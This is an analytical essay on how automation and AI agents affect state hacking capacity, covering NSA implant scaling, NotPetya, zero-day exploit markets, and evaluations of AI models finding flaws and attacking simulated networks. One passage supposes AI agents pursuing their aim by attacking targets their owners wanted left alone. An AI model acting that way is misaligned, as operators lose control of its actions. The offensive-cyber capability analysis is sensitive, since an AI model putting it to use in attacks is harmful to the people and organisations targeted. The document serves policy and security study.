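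The NSA's network had also grown at least 140-fold before TURBINE, from 100 to 150 implants in 2004 to 21,252 in 2008. The Intercept attributes this early growth to new hackers and new malware tools. The number then more than tripled to 68,975 by 2011, a period that includes TURBINE's first year or so. Automation may have helped with that increase, but the agency had already shown that it could expand greatly by hiring people and giving them better tools.

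The number of implants is also a poor measure of how much spying the NSA did. Gellman and Nakashima found that GENIE, its project for breaking into foreign systems and keeping access to them, fully used only 8,448 of its implanted machines in 2011, about 12 percent. They blame the need for human operators and put GENIE's staff at 1,870. But the project's leaked budget, NSA's *Computer Network Operations*, shows that 1,870 was the number of positions requested for 2013; GENIE had 1,566 in 2011.

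The budget also sets goals for 2013, which make it possible to estimate how much labor the agency expected to save.

| GENIE | 2011 | 2013 goal or request |
|---|---|---|
| Implanted machines | 68,975 | 85,000–96,000 |
| Machines in full or active use | 8,448 | 9,000–10,000 |
| Machines cited in intelligence reports | unknown | 750–800 |
| Staff positions | 1,566 | 1,870 |
| Machines in active use per position | 5.4 | 4.8–5.3 |

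The NSA planned for roughly the same number of machines per position as before, or slightly fewer. If TURBINE had removed the labor limit, each employee should have been able to handle many more. The comparison is rough, because the positions include engineers and developers as well as operators, and "full use" and "active" may not mean exactly the same thing. The agency may also have left many implants idle on purpose. An intelligence official told Gellman and Nakashima that an implant could be like a window left unlocked for a later visit.

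Even so, the agency did not expect automation to let it manage with fewer people. The same budget paid for more automation, to reduce the number of operations run by hand, and training for more operators and analysts.

The NSA expected to cite fewer than one in 100 implanted machines in its intelligence reports. Perhaps most of the machines held nothing interesting, or analysts couldn't read everything that came back, as seems to have happened at the Chinese contractor i-Soon. Either way, controlling more implants would have produced less additional intelligence than the planned number of implants suggests.

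More implants did not necessarily mean more attacks either. American intelligence services carried out 231 offensive operations in 2011, about one for every 300 machines in the GENIE network. Most offensive operations only interfered with data or with how a machine worked, for example by slowing its connection. A defense official later counted one or none, presumably because he included only military operations. PPD-20, issued in 2012, largely did not apply to the spy agencies.

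### NotPetya: reach without operators

Sandworm, the GRU unit that later attacked Kyivstar, released NotPetya in June 2017. It hid the malware in an update to M.E.Doc, a popular Ukrainian accounting program, so the program's own update system delivered it to customers. NotPetya then spread through their networks by itself and destroyed the data on infected computers. It displayed a ransom demand, but paying could not recover the files because no decryption key existed.

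Maschmeyer estimates in *The Subversive Trilemma* that Sandworm took six months to develop NotPetya from existing malware. During that time, the hackers tested a similar way of spreading malware at two financial institutions, broke into M.E.Doc's maker, and used its server to infect 134 victims with another program. People therefore still did most of the preparation, and NotPetya automated the work inside each victim's network during the attack.

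If 20 people worked on it full time for those six months, they spent about 19,200 hours, or a little over two minutes on each of 500,000 computers. The team size is invented, but even a team of 100 would have spent less than 12 minutes on each. Human operators could not break into computers one by one at that rate.

The 500,000 is a rough estimate for Ukraine alone, from an anonymous security expert who extrapolated from the companies he had helped. Maschmeyer reports that NotPetya reached organizations in 65 countries, including Russia's state oil company, Rosneft. It also hit the Danish shipping company Maersk. About three-quarters of the targets were in Ukraine.

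The attack reduced Ukraine's 2017 GDP by about 0.5 percent, according to Maschmeyer. He cites a Ukrainian news article from July 8, 11 days after the malware activated, so the figure must have been partly a forecast. Lawfare puts the worldwide damage at an estimated $10 billion. Damage and lost GDP are different things, but 0.5 percent of Ukraine's GDP is a small fraction of $10 billion, so most of the cost probably fell on other countries.

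Maschmeyer argues that NotPetya's spread beyond Ukraine was an accident. He cites forensic work by the security company ESET, which concluded that Sandworm had underestimated how far the malware would spread. The damage to Rosneft supports him, since Russian officers had no obvious reason to attack their own state's oil company. They may still have known that NotPetya could escape from Ukraine and accepted the risk, but in either case they could not stop it once they had released it.

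The United States imposed sanctions on Russia over NotPetya and later charged six GRU officers. Ukraine continued to move closer to the European Union, which Russia had wanted to prevent.

### Scale against control

Maschmeyer thinks NotPetya illustrates a general problem for hackers. They want an operation to be fast, to have intense effects and to stay under control, but improving one of these tends to make the other two worse. Intensity includes both the harm to each victim and the number of victims. Hackers who hurry have less time to study the target, which leads them to make mistakes. Infecting more computers makes it more likely that someone will notice.

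A simple formula shows how quickly the risk of discovery can grow. If each victim has a probability p of noticing the intrusion, and they notice independently, then

chance that none of n victims notices = (1 − p)^n

When p is 1 percent, an operation against ten victims has about a 90 percent chance of staying secret. Against 100 victims the chance is about 37 percent, and against 1,000 it is less than one in 20,000. This matters most when the victims all have the same malware, because one discovery can then expose the whole operation. A spying program like TURBINE needed to stay secret, but NotPetya didn't because it destroyed data openly.

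Sandworm's next attack, BadRabbit, in October 2017, is Maschmeyer's main evidence that more control makes an attack smaller and slower to develop. The hackers made the damage reversible and used fake software updates that victims had to install themselves. BadRabbit hit only about 200 targets and took around a year to develop, twice as long as NotPetya.

BadRabbit's small number of victims fits Maschmeyer's theory, but a single pair of attacks isn't enough to show that better control kept the number low. By his dates, work on BadRabbit began about three months before work on NotPetya, so BadRabbit may have taken longer because the same unit was busy with both. Also, 65 percent of BadRabbit's victims were in Russia, which is an odd result for a Russian operation under better control.

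Malware's makers can still limit what it does even if they can't control where it spreads. Stuxnet infected more than 100,000 computers in India, Indonesia and elsewhere, according to War on the Rocks, but its makers had designed it to act only on a specific industrial control system at one plant. But because it spread, a Belarusian antivirus company found it and exposed the operation.

Healey (2022) objects that Maschmeyer's argument ignores several key factors and so underrates how useful cyber operations can be. Maschmeyer (2022) replies in *The Subversive Trilemma in Cyber Conflict and Beyond* that the trade-offs affect every operation that depends on secretly exploiting a system. But he had described them as holding "all else equal", so a more skilled team might be faster than a less skilled one and also have more control. He allows for this, though he thinks hackers would need both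 exceptional skill and exceptional luck to escape the trade-offs.

With TURBINE, the NSA automated routine jobs on machines it already understood and left the rest to people. It could give an implant new orders, but the program's size still depended partly on how many people the agency had. Sandworm could not steer NotPetya after releasing it, but the malware spread much further than Sandworm's staff could have taken it by hand.

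The NSA's approach had its own risks, since a mistake in a rule for controlling a group of implants could affect thousands of machines before anyone noticed. Matt Blaze, a computer security researcher, asked The Intercept how anyone could know that TURBINE was working correctly and hitting only the intended targets. Mikko Hypponen of the security company F-Secure thought that millions of implants could not possibly be well targeted.

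### What AI agents might change

Rules and self-spreading malware both work badly when a network differs from what their makers expected. Sandworm had this problem in December 2016, when it used automated malware to cut power at a substation near Kyiv. The malware was also supposed to damage equipment, but according to Maschmeyer, the hackers had misunderstood how the system handled network addresses, so some commands went to the wrong addresses. Power was back in 75 minutes. The malware could not notice and correct the mistake, as a skilled operator watching the attack might have done.

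If an AI agent can examine an unfamiliar network, notice that a step has failed and try something else, it could do some of the work that TURBINE left to people. If it also follows its instructions, it could avoid attacking a victim like Rosneft, which NotPetya could not do. A state with many such agents would have some of NotPetya's reach without giving up as much control.

The number of networks a program can handle depends heavily on how often the automation needs help:

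networks per month = operator hours per month / (share that need a person × hours for each)

Suppose ten operators have 1,600 hours a month and need 20 hours for each network they handle themselves.

| Networks that need a person | Networks the program can handle per month |
|---|---|
| All of them | 80 |
| 30 percent | about 267 |
| 3 percent | about 2,667 |

Rules might get a program to the second row if its targets are fairly similar. Agents might get it to the third, depending on the share of exceptions, which tests on simulated networks can begin to measure. The formula also assumes that the agent knows when it needs help. If it misreads a network and carries on, the operators will be less busy, but the operation may fail or cause unintended damage.

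Agents could also get out of their owners' control in a way that NotPetya did not. NotPetya spread further than its makers expected, but it only ran the code they had given it. An agent chooses its own steps, so it could misunderstand its aim or pursue it by attacking something its owner wanted left alone. People could prevent some of this by approving each important step, but they would then be directing the operation themselves again.

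## Zero-day exploits: human supply and AI discovery

NotPetya spread as far as it did partly because its makers could use an exploit that had leaked from US intelligence. A state that can't rely on such leaks has to find software flaws and write exploits itself, or buy them. Few people are good at this work, but in April 2026 the AI company Anthropic published evidence that one of its models could do much of it.

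### From a flaw to a tool

After finding a flaw, researchers have to work out whether an attacker could use it, since many flaws only make a program crash. If the flaw looks promising, they write an exploit and test it on different versions of the software. A government buyer also wants to know how often the exploit fails, because a failed attempt may leave suspicious traces on the target's machine.

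Modern systems have several layers of protection, so attackers often join exploits into a chain, in which each link gets past one layer. According to *Crash (exploit) and burn* (DeSombre Bernsen, 2025), attackers now often need a chain to achieve anything on an up-to-date business system. Chains are also harder to make reliable. If a chain has four links and each works 90 percent of the time, independently of the others, the whole chain works about 66 percent of the time (0.9⁴). For the chain to work 90 percent of the time, each link has to work about 97 percent of the time.

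There are good data on how long this work takes, but they are old. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart 2017), a study for the research institute RAND, covers more than 200 zero-day exploits from 2002 to 2016, nearly all developed by one private group. Once the group had found a flaw, it took a median of 22 days to produce a working exploit, which matches the three weeks that Murphy and Stone cite. It finished 71 percent of its exploits within a month, but one took 955 days. The two slowest were delayed because they were unreliable, and one kept working in the lab but failing on real targets.

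The group's records don't include the time it spent looking for flaws. People in the business told Ablon and Bogart that finding a flaw generally takes longer than building the exploit, so the whole job probably took more than six weeks. DeSombre Bernsen's sources say the job now takes six to 18 months of full-time work for a widely used product, up from days or weeks in the early 2000s. They attribute the change to better security at companies such as Apple and Google.

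### A few hundred people

DeSombre Bernsen interviewed about 30 people for the Atlantic Council, including company founders, intelligence officials and officials who buy technology for the Pentagon. Her sources estimated that thousands of people worldwide can find a zero-day and write an exploit for it, but that the number who do so consistently is in the low hundreds. If there are 300 of them and each exploit takes one person six to 18 months, they produce 200 to 600 exploits a year in total for all buyers worldwide.

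That number is hard to increase quickly. Several companies told DeSombre Bernsen that engineers fresh from university need a year or more of training before they can produce anything marketable. The NSA recognizes 461 centers of excellence in cybersecurity, but only 21 are certified to teach cyber operations. Many of the government's programs lead students into defensive jobs. American students who learn to hack often do so in university clubs, which may disappear if they lose their funding or a professor's support.

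Researchers are also hard to keep. Most leave within a decade for less risky parts of the security industry. A company may depend on one or two big sales a year, and a single faulty exploit can bankrupt a small company. Researchers face North Korean hackers who try to steal their tools and foreign spies who approach them at conferences, pretending to work for friendly governments.

The evidence for the training gap is fairly strong, since several companies described it. The claim that most researchers leave within a decade comes from only one former company founder. Many of the people interviewed would benefit if the government spent more on exploits. DeSombre Bernsen discloses that many were colleagues from the industry and that one was her husband, who runs a Pentagon research program to automate making exploit chains. But the rising price of exploits also suggests that people who can make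 them are scarce.

### Where the money goes in the United States

A former official in the White House's cyber office told DeSombre Bernsen that a researcher who doesn't know the market may sell a good flaw for $100,000. After it passes through middlemen, the customer may pay $750,000 to $1 million. Better-informed sellers presumably get more, so a markup of 7.5 to 10 times is probably closer to the worst case than to the average.

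Middlemen are common because a seller needs either an existing government contract or an introduction to the right official. Small companies struggle with the audits and security clearances that contracts require, and foreigners generally can't get clearances. But American suppliers rely on researchers from Europe, South America and allied English-speaking countries, whose work may therefore reach the government through extra layers of contractors. The buyer may then not know who found the flaw, and the researcher may not know whether a middleman has sold it to several governments.

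The markup limits how much the government would save if the researcher's labor became cheaper. If the researcher gets $100,000 of a $750,000 price, halving the researcher's share saves $50,000, or about 7 percent, as long as the middlemen still take $650,000. Ablon and Bogart concluded in 2017 that most of an exploit's cost came from its value and scarcity rather than from labor. AI could save the government much more if it let an agency make its own exploits, or if it made exploits so plentiful that prices fell.

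American agencies also waste some of the skilled labor they pay for. Some won't tell suppliers what they want to attack, so researchers can spend months on an exploit that nobody buys. Others object when a supplier offers the same exploit to another agency. These practices help keep operations secret, but the United States could probably get more usable exploits from the same researchers by buying differently.

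### How China gets more from each flaw

China has organized its supply of exploits much more deliberately than the United States. Its ten biggest national hacking contests attract more than 11,000 participants each on average. The US Cyber Open, the largest contest with American government support, attracts 2,000. China has about four times as many people, so each of its contests is only slightly larger relative to population, but China has at least ten of them.

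In 2018 China in effect banned its hackers from traveling to contests abroad and required them to report any flaws they found at domestic ones to the police ministry. That ministry gets the flaws found at the Tianfu Cup, a famous contest founded the same year. If a flaw isn't ready to use, the ministry passes it to private companies to develop further.

Since 2021, software companies operating in China, including foreign ones, have had to report flaws to the government within 48 hours. An engineer at the Chinese company Alibaba instead reported a serious flaw in Log4j, which is widely used software, to the American foundation that maintains it. In response, regulators suspended a security partnership with Alibaba for six months. The rule gives the government early knowledge of flaws without paying anyone to find them. Someone still has to turn the flaws into working exploits, although the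 government encourages companies to include code that demonstrates them.

China also uses its exploits more widely. According to DeSombre Bernsen, elite teams get a new zero-day first, and once someone else discovers it, the government makes it available to less skilled groups. In 2021 a Chinese group was exploiting a flaw in Microsoft Exchange, an email server, two days before a Taiwanese researcher reported it to Microsoft. Other Chinese groups began using it before Microsoft issued a fix on March 2, and mass exploitation started a day later.

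Sharing exploits this way lets attackers use the work of a few experts against thousands of victims, but it also makes the attacks easier to detect and trace.

Some skilled Chinese researchers still help secure American products. From 2017 to 2023, Chinese researchers accounted for 27 percent of the flaws reported to the reward programs of Apple, Microsoft and Google's Android, and the companies presumably fixed most of them.

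Uren (2025), in *Comparing the American and Chinese Zero-Day Pipelines*, praises DeSombre Bernsen's account of the American system. He finds her account of China less insightful because it relies on what Americans think instead of on Chinese experts. This criticism is fair, but it applies mainly to her claims about how the Chinese government shares exploits, since China's disclosure rules are public.

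### What Mythos Preview found

Anthropic announced the model Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026. At first the company gave access only to selected companies and open-source developers, so they could start fixing flaws before similar models became widely available. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes about a month of tests by a small team at Anthropic.

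Anthropic's Mythos model found thousands of flaws that the company believes are of high or critical severity. Anthropic says the flaws included some in every major operating system and web browser. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reports that Opus 4.6, the last model Anthropic had released to the public, had found about 500 zero-days in open-source software.

The searches were cheap. Carlini and colleagues give costs for two, one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and one in FFmpeg, software that many video services use.

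| Software | Number of runs | Cost | Main results |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBSD | about 1,000 | under $20,000 | A 27-year-old flaw that lets an attacker crash machines remotely, and several dozen other findings |
| FFmpeg | several hundred | about $10,000 | A 16-year-old flaw that would be hard to exploit, and several other important ones |

If "several dozen" means about 40, each finding in OpenBSD cost less than $500. The run that found the 27-year-old flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have predicted which of the thousand runs would find it. These figures exclude pay for the researchers and the people who checked the results, so the true cost was higher.

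These costs are hard to compare with the $100,000 a researcher might get for a good flaw. A government usually wants a way into a system, while the most serious flaw the model found in OpenBSD only lets an attacker crash the system. A crash might be enough for a disruptive attack, but it would be of little use to a spy.

The model needed little human help. Researchers chose the software, set it up on an isolated machine and asked the model in a short paragraph to find a flaw. The model made almost all of its discoveries without further help, and researchers could run many copies at the same time. Some Anthropic engineers with no formal security training left it to search overnight and had a complete, working exploit in the morning. An organization with such a model might not need to spend a year training each engineer for that part of the job.

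### Working exploits and reliable ones

Mythos Preview improved even more at building exploits than at finding flaws. Opus 4.6 had found flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine, which runs code from websites, but turned them into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. When Anthropic repeated the experiment, Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times and partly succeeded another 29 times. The next version of Firefox had already fixed all these flaws, so the experiment measures skill at building exploits rather than the number of new zero-days. Several of the 181 successful attempts may also have used the same flaw.

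Another test covered roughly 1,000 open-source projects and graded the worst crash each model could cause on a five-level scale. Opus 4.6 reached the third level at best, and only once. Mythos Preview reached the fifth level, full control over how a program runs, on ten fully patched targets. It made one run from each of about 7,000 starting points, so about one run in 700 reached that level, but an attacker who can afford 7,000 runs doesn't need a high success rate.

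The model could also chain flaws together. For one browser exploit, it combined four flaws and escaped two layers of protection. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that the model's ability to combine the pieces into a complete attack concerned them most in testing.

It found a serious flaw in software that cloud companies use to keep their customers' machines separate, but it could not produce a working exploit for it. The thousands of flaws it found therefore can't all be counted as exploits.

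| Step | Human researchers | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Find a flaw | Generally longer than building the exploit | Thousands of flaws in about a month |
| Build a working exploit | Median of 22 days in 2002–2016 | 181 successes with Firefox flaws that were already fixed |
| Make it reliable and quiet on a real target | More than two years in the worst cases | Much less evidence, since the searches used isolated test machines |

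The last step matters most to a state that wants to attack a particular target. The target may run a slightly different version of the software or have security tools that detect the attempt. A model can fail hundreds of times on a test machine and lose only money, but a spy agency may get only one try at the real target. The agency also needs someone to decide whether an exploit is reliable enough to risk an operation on.

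AI agents could do much of the testing by running an exploit thousands of times on copies of the target, but they need the copies first. Anyone can download open-source software such as OpenBSD, but a team that wants to attack a power station may have to buy the same equipment and set up a lab. Test equipment and labs were already part of the cost of an exploit in 2017, and better AI models don't remove that cost.

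### How far outsiders can check

By April 2026, the software's makers had fully fixed fewer than 1 percent of the potential flaws. Anthropic kept most of the others secret to prevent attackers from using them, so outsiders could not confirm that they were real.

Security contractors reviewed 198 of the model's reports. They gave the same severity rating as the model in 89 percent of them and were within one level in 98 percent. Anthropic hired the contractors and sent them the reports that looked most severe, so the 198 may not be typical of the thousands nobody had reviewed. A correct severity rating also doesn't prove that anyone could build a reliable exploit.

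The software's maintainers are more independent. They fixed the old flaw in OpenBSD and three in FFmpeg, which is strong evidence that those flaws were real. Anthropic had earlier sent 112 flaws found by Opus 4.6 to Firefox, and all of them turned out to be real.

This accuracy is partly due to the team's focus on memory errors, which existing tools can confirm automatically. The model might produce more false alarms with other flaws, such as a mistake in the rules about which users may see a file.

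Anthropic also published cryptographic fingerprints of some of its secret findings. A fingerprint is a short code computed from a document, and it changes if anyone alters the document. Anthropic promised to release each of these findings within 135 days of reporting the flaw to the software's maker. Outsiders can then recompute the code and confirm that the company already had the finding in April, but a match doesn't show how useful the flaw would be to an attacker.

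Anthropic benefits commercially if customers think its models are powerful. Logan Graham, who leads the team that tests them for dangers, told Axios that Mythos Preview can find "tens of thousands of vulnerabilities", which is more than the company had documented. Anthropic's written account is still fairly credible, because it describes failures and includes claims that outsiders can check later.

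Other developers probably won't be far behind. According to an unnamed source quoted by Axios, OpenAI was finalizing a similar model in April, also for a small group of companies. Carlini and colleagues say that they did not train Mythos Preview specifically to find or exploit flaws, and that its skill came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. If so, any laboratory that builds an equally good general model should expect it to be good at finding and exploiting flaws too.

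China also has experience with automated searches for software flaws. Since 2021, an AI tool from the Chinese company Huawei has been a major contributor to Linux, a widely used operating system. Most of the tool's contributions fix previously unknown flaws.

### Defenders with the same models

Defenders can use these models too, and every flaw they fix may make an attacker's exploit useless. Carlini and colleagues expect AI to help defenders more in the long run, though they acknowledge that attackers might benefit more at first. They compare AI with fuzzing, in which a tool feeds a program huge amounts of random input to make it crash. Fuzzing is now a standard way to secure software, though people once feared it would help attackers.

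How quickly exploits expire matters as much as how quickly attackers make them. In the RAND data, an exploit lasted 6.9 years on average before its flaw became public, though a quarter lasted less than about 18 months and another quarter more than 9.5 years. In the long run:

exploits in stock = new exploits per year × average years each lasts

A group that makes ten exploits a year, with an average life of 6.9 years, would eventually have 69 working at a time. If defenders used AI to reduce the average life to 1.4 years, the group would have only 14. To keep 69, it would need to make about 49 a year, nearly five times as many. An average life of 1.4 years is plausible because the few exploits that the group in the RAND study bought from outsiders lasted that long on average.

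But defenders have to find the same flaws as attackers. Ablon and Bogart estimated that outsiders found and disclosed about 5.7 percent of the flaws in a stockpile over a year. They suggest that private exploit developers and public researchers may have looked for different flaws with different methods. If both sides use similar AI models, they may find the same flaws more often. Anthropic had to direct copies of its model to different parts of each program to reduce the chance of finding the same flaw hundreds of times.

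The benefit of fixing flaws also depends on how many there are. Dan Geer, the security expert whom Smeets quotes, has argued that flaws are scarce enough for the US government to buy up most of those on the market, while Bruce Schneier, another security expert, thinks they are plentiful. If Geer is right, defenders could eventually fix most of the useful ones, but on Schneier's view an attacker who loses one flaw can find another. The thousands that Mythos Preview found in a month support Schneier for now, but finding far fewer in later searches of the same software would support Geer.

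Fixing flaws takes labor as well. If a model found 3,000 flaws in a month and people needed eight hours to check and fix each one, the work would take 24,000 hours, enough to occupy 150 people for a month. Anthropic checks its reports before sending them so that it doesn't overwhelm software maintainers. AI can write many of the fixes, but maintainers still have to make sure that each fix doesn't break something else. Attackers only have to check the few flaws they want to use.

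Once a fix is out, its users still have to install it. Publishing a fix tells attackers that the flaw exists, so they can try to build an exploit for machines that still have it. If they start that day, then

days the attacker can use the flaw = days until the owner installs the fix − days to build the exploit

The next table compares RAND's median of 22 days with an invented figure of one day for an attacker with AI.

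| The owner installs the fix after | Usable days if the exploit takes 22 days | Usable days if it takes one day |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 0 | 13 |
| 30 days | 8 | 29 |
| 150 days | 128 | 149 |

Owners who install fixes within a few weeks lose the most protection, because attackers used to need about that long to build an exploit. Owners who wait five months were already exposed for most of that time. This problem is already real, since Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview can also turn known flaws into exploits.

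A large wave of fixes could therefore make some organizations less safe, at least for a while. A technology company that updates its machines within a day would benefit, but attackers might suddenly have exploits for hundreds of flaws that a water utility hasn't fixed because it can rarely shut down its equipment. Some old software is no longer maintained, so its flaws will stay unfixed for as long as people use it.

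### Were exploits the limiting stage?

Most operations probably didn't need zero-days. DeSombre Bernsen studied the market for them, but she agrees with Smeets that attackers can usually manage without them by phishing or using known flaws. An attacker with a stolen password may not need any exploit.

Zero-days matter more against well-defended targets, which fix known flaws quickly and train their staff to recognize phishing. Stuxnet relied on four zero-days. In 2017 Ablon and Bogart thought that any serious attacker could get an affordable zero-day for almost any target. This is probably less true now, at least for phones and other products with strong protection. A price of $1 million is a much larger obstacle for a small state than for the United States, so AI that makes exploits cheaply could help poorer programs more than rich ones.

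A program can also reuse an exploit, unlike an operator's time. If a researcher spends a year (1,920 hours) on an exploit, the labor comes to about 19 hours per target across 100 targets and about two hours across 1,000. A program can therefore carry out many operations with few exploits, as long as nobody discovers the exploits.

But each use of an exploit makes its discovery more likely. A Chinese group was using a flaw associated with the NSA's hacking tools before those tools leaked in 2017. The group may have found the flaw independently, or detected an NSA exploit and copied it. If AI could replace a lost exploit in days, agencies would have less reason to save their best ones for important targets. They could use a different exploit for each target, so one discovery would not expose the others.

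Cheaper exploits would increase the number of attacks only if the supply of exploits, or the fear of losing them, were limiting a state's cyber program. They might have helped Russia in 2022, when it seems to have run short of working tools and access to new networks. But its hackers would still have needed just as long to move through each network after getting in.

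## AI agents on simulated networks

An attacker with a working exploit still has to operate live inside the target's network, and US military operators train for one to three years to do this. The best public measurements of how well AI agents do this work come from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which lets agents attack cyber ranges, simulated networks it has built to resemble those of companies.

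### A 32-step attack

In a cyber range called The Last Ones, an agent attacks a simulated company network of about 20 computers spread over four subnetworks. It starts with access to the network and has to complete 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely. AISI estimates in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* that a human expert would need about 20 hours, though an earlier account of the range gave 14 hours.

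AISI usually gives each model ten attempts, with up to 100 million tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) for each. Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average and never finished. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the attack, in 3 of 10 attempts. A newer version finished in 6 of 10, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished in 3 of 10. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gave GPT-5.5's earlier result as 2 of 10.

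AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), later tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 finished once in ten attempts, while the two best models finished six and seven times.

| Model | Average steps completed (of 32) | Complete attacks |
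|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (Chinese, June 2026) | 11 | none reported |
| Opus 4.6 | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| Kimi K3 (Chinese, July 2026) | 17 | 1 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, first version | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| Best American models by mid-2026 | 28.5 | 6 and 7 of 10 |

Ten attempts are too few to measure a success rate precisely. A model that finishes 3 of 10 could have a true rate from about 7 to 65 percent (the 95 percent confidence interval), and for 6 of 10 the interval is about 26 to 88 percent. The improvement between the two versions of Mythos Preview could therefore be partly luck. But luck is very unlikely to explain why several models now finish an attack that none could finish before April 2026.

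These results give a first estimate of how often an agent needs a person's help. If agents finish 60 percent of the networks alone and people do the other 40 percent from the beginning, a team of ten operators that could handle 80 networks a month without agents could handle 200 with them. This assumes that a failed attempt does no harm, which is true on a range because AISI can start again with a fresh copy of the network.

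### What an attempt costs

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the cost of a 100-million-token attempt at about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model is not necessarily the best value, because it did not get as far as Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model that was seven months older and not among the best at hacking.

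For comparison, the Army pays about $133,000 for each year of work from a newly trained ION, not counting salary. At 1,920 working hours a year, 20 hours cost almost $1,400. An agent that costs $85 per attempt and succeeds one time in ten would cost $850 per success. Someone still has to set up the agents and check their work, so the real saving is smaller than these figures suggest. But the price of running the model is unlikely to stop a state from trying.

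A state may worry more about depending on a foreign company that can watch what it does and cut off its access. GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4-Pro and Kimi K3 are open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. AISI found that the first two performed about as well as the leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. States that can't get the best American models therefore probably have to wait only months for something similar, unless the gap widens again. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks during the tests.

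### Agents where novices failed

RAND has also compared AI agents with people on capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player breaks into a system to find hidden text. In an earlier study, RAND gave people the best chatbots of August 2025 and up to eight hours. The participants included novices and more technical people, some with a background in cybersecurity. They generally struggled, and almost nobody solved the harder challenges. The chatbots may have helped, but any effect was too small to distinguish from chance.

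RAND gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, using the models Sonnet and Opus 4.6 (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*). The models solved every challenge, each in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers gave instructions that contained no meaningful knowledge of hacking, and stepped in only when a program hung.

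RAND's later study used newer models and had them act on the target themselves instead of advising a person who carried out each step. The results can't show how much each change mattered, but having the model act is important for a labor shortage because an agent may need a person for only a few minutes, while a chatbot needs one at the keyboard for eight hours.

The title claims slightly more than RAND tested. The researchers ran the agents themselves and inferred that novices who could install Claude Code could do the same. This is reasonable, but a novice might not notice when an agent has misunderstood its task. One model also benefited from another model's earlier progress on a target, so some of the times and costs may be lower than they would be on a fresh target.

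Capture-the-flag challenges also test skills one at a time, and they are nearly too easy to measure the best models. Before April 2025 no model could complete AISI's expert-level challenges, and a year later Mythos Preview succeeded at 73 percent of them. In February 2026 AISI estimated that the length of the hacking tasks models could reliably complete was doubling every 4.7 months, down from its November 2025 estimate of eight months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than either trend predicted.

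The RAND result suggests that a state's less-trained staff could handle simple targets, which would free IONs for difficult ones. It provides little evidence about how much agents help experts.

### Ten attempts at once

If an agent succeeds only sometimes, its owner can run it again. When each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, then

chance of at least one success in n attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^n

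At Mythos Preview's original success rate of 30 percent, ten attempts have a 97 percent chance of at least one success, because 0.7¹⁰ is about 0.03. At a success rate of 10 percent, the chance is still 65 percent. A human team would rarely attack the same network ten times from the beginning, but ten agents can do it in parallel for the price of ten runs.

The 97 percent figure is uncertain. The true success rate per attempt could be as low as 7 percent, and the chance of at least one success in ten attempts would then be only about half.

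A more serious problem is that attempts on the same real network are not independent, because copies of one model have the same gaps in their knowledge. Suppose a model succeeds in 30 percent of attempts because it can always take over three networks in ten and never the other seven. Ten attempts on a randomly chosen network would then have the same 30 percent chance of success as one attempt.

Putting several agents on a network together may not help much either. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026), Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues let Opus 4.6 attack a commercial training network of 15 machines for about eight hours. A single agent found 14 of the 27 flags, and so did a group of agents working separately. A team whose members could communicate reached 19, but the researchers could verify only 14, and the team had looked up published solutions, which don't exist for real targets.

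Defenders make the attempts even less independent. A failed attempt on a range costs the attacker nothing except money, but on a watched network it may set off an alarm, after which the defenders look for the intruder and close the way in. Suppose the attacker makes one attempt after another, a share d of the failed ones alerts the defenders, and an alert ends the whole operation. Each attempt then has three possible outcomes. It succeeds, it fails and raises the alarm, or it fails quietly and the attacker can try again. Only the first two end the operation, so with unlimited attempts

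chance of success = p / (p + (1 − p) × d)

The table gives the results for ten attempts when p is 30 percent.

| Share of failed attempts that alert the defenders | Chance of success within ten attempts |
|---|---|
| None | 97 percent |
| 10 percent | 80 percent |
| 50 percent | 46 percent |
| All | 30 percent |

If half of the failures alert the defenders, even unlimited attempts give the attacker only a 46 percent chance of success. The chance reaches 90 percent only if fewer than about one failure in 20 alerts them. Running all ten attempts at once helps only if one of the agents finishes before the defenders react, and ten intruders are probably easier to detect than one.

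Repetition works much better for attackers who don't care which network they break into. Ten attempts on ten different companies, each with a 30 percent chance of success, produce three break-ins on average, and an alarm at one company may not warn the others in time. Agents that fail often are therefore more useful for untargeted attacks, which Smeets already considers easy, than for an operation against one particular ministry or power company.

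### Networks with defenses

The Last Ones has no defenders or security tools, and AISI doesn't penalize a model for actions that would set off an alarm. The range's builders also planted a route through the network, so a solution certainly exists. AISI has since built harder ranges, and in December 2026 it published results from one of them, Zero Energy, a simulated company that does sensitive commercial research. Its network has stronger security and no planted route.

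AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that these two OpenAI models took over the research part of the network in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the counts as 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking. Twelve successes in a row are compatible with a failure rate of about one in five, but even at that rate an attacker would very rarely need ten attempts to succeed.

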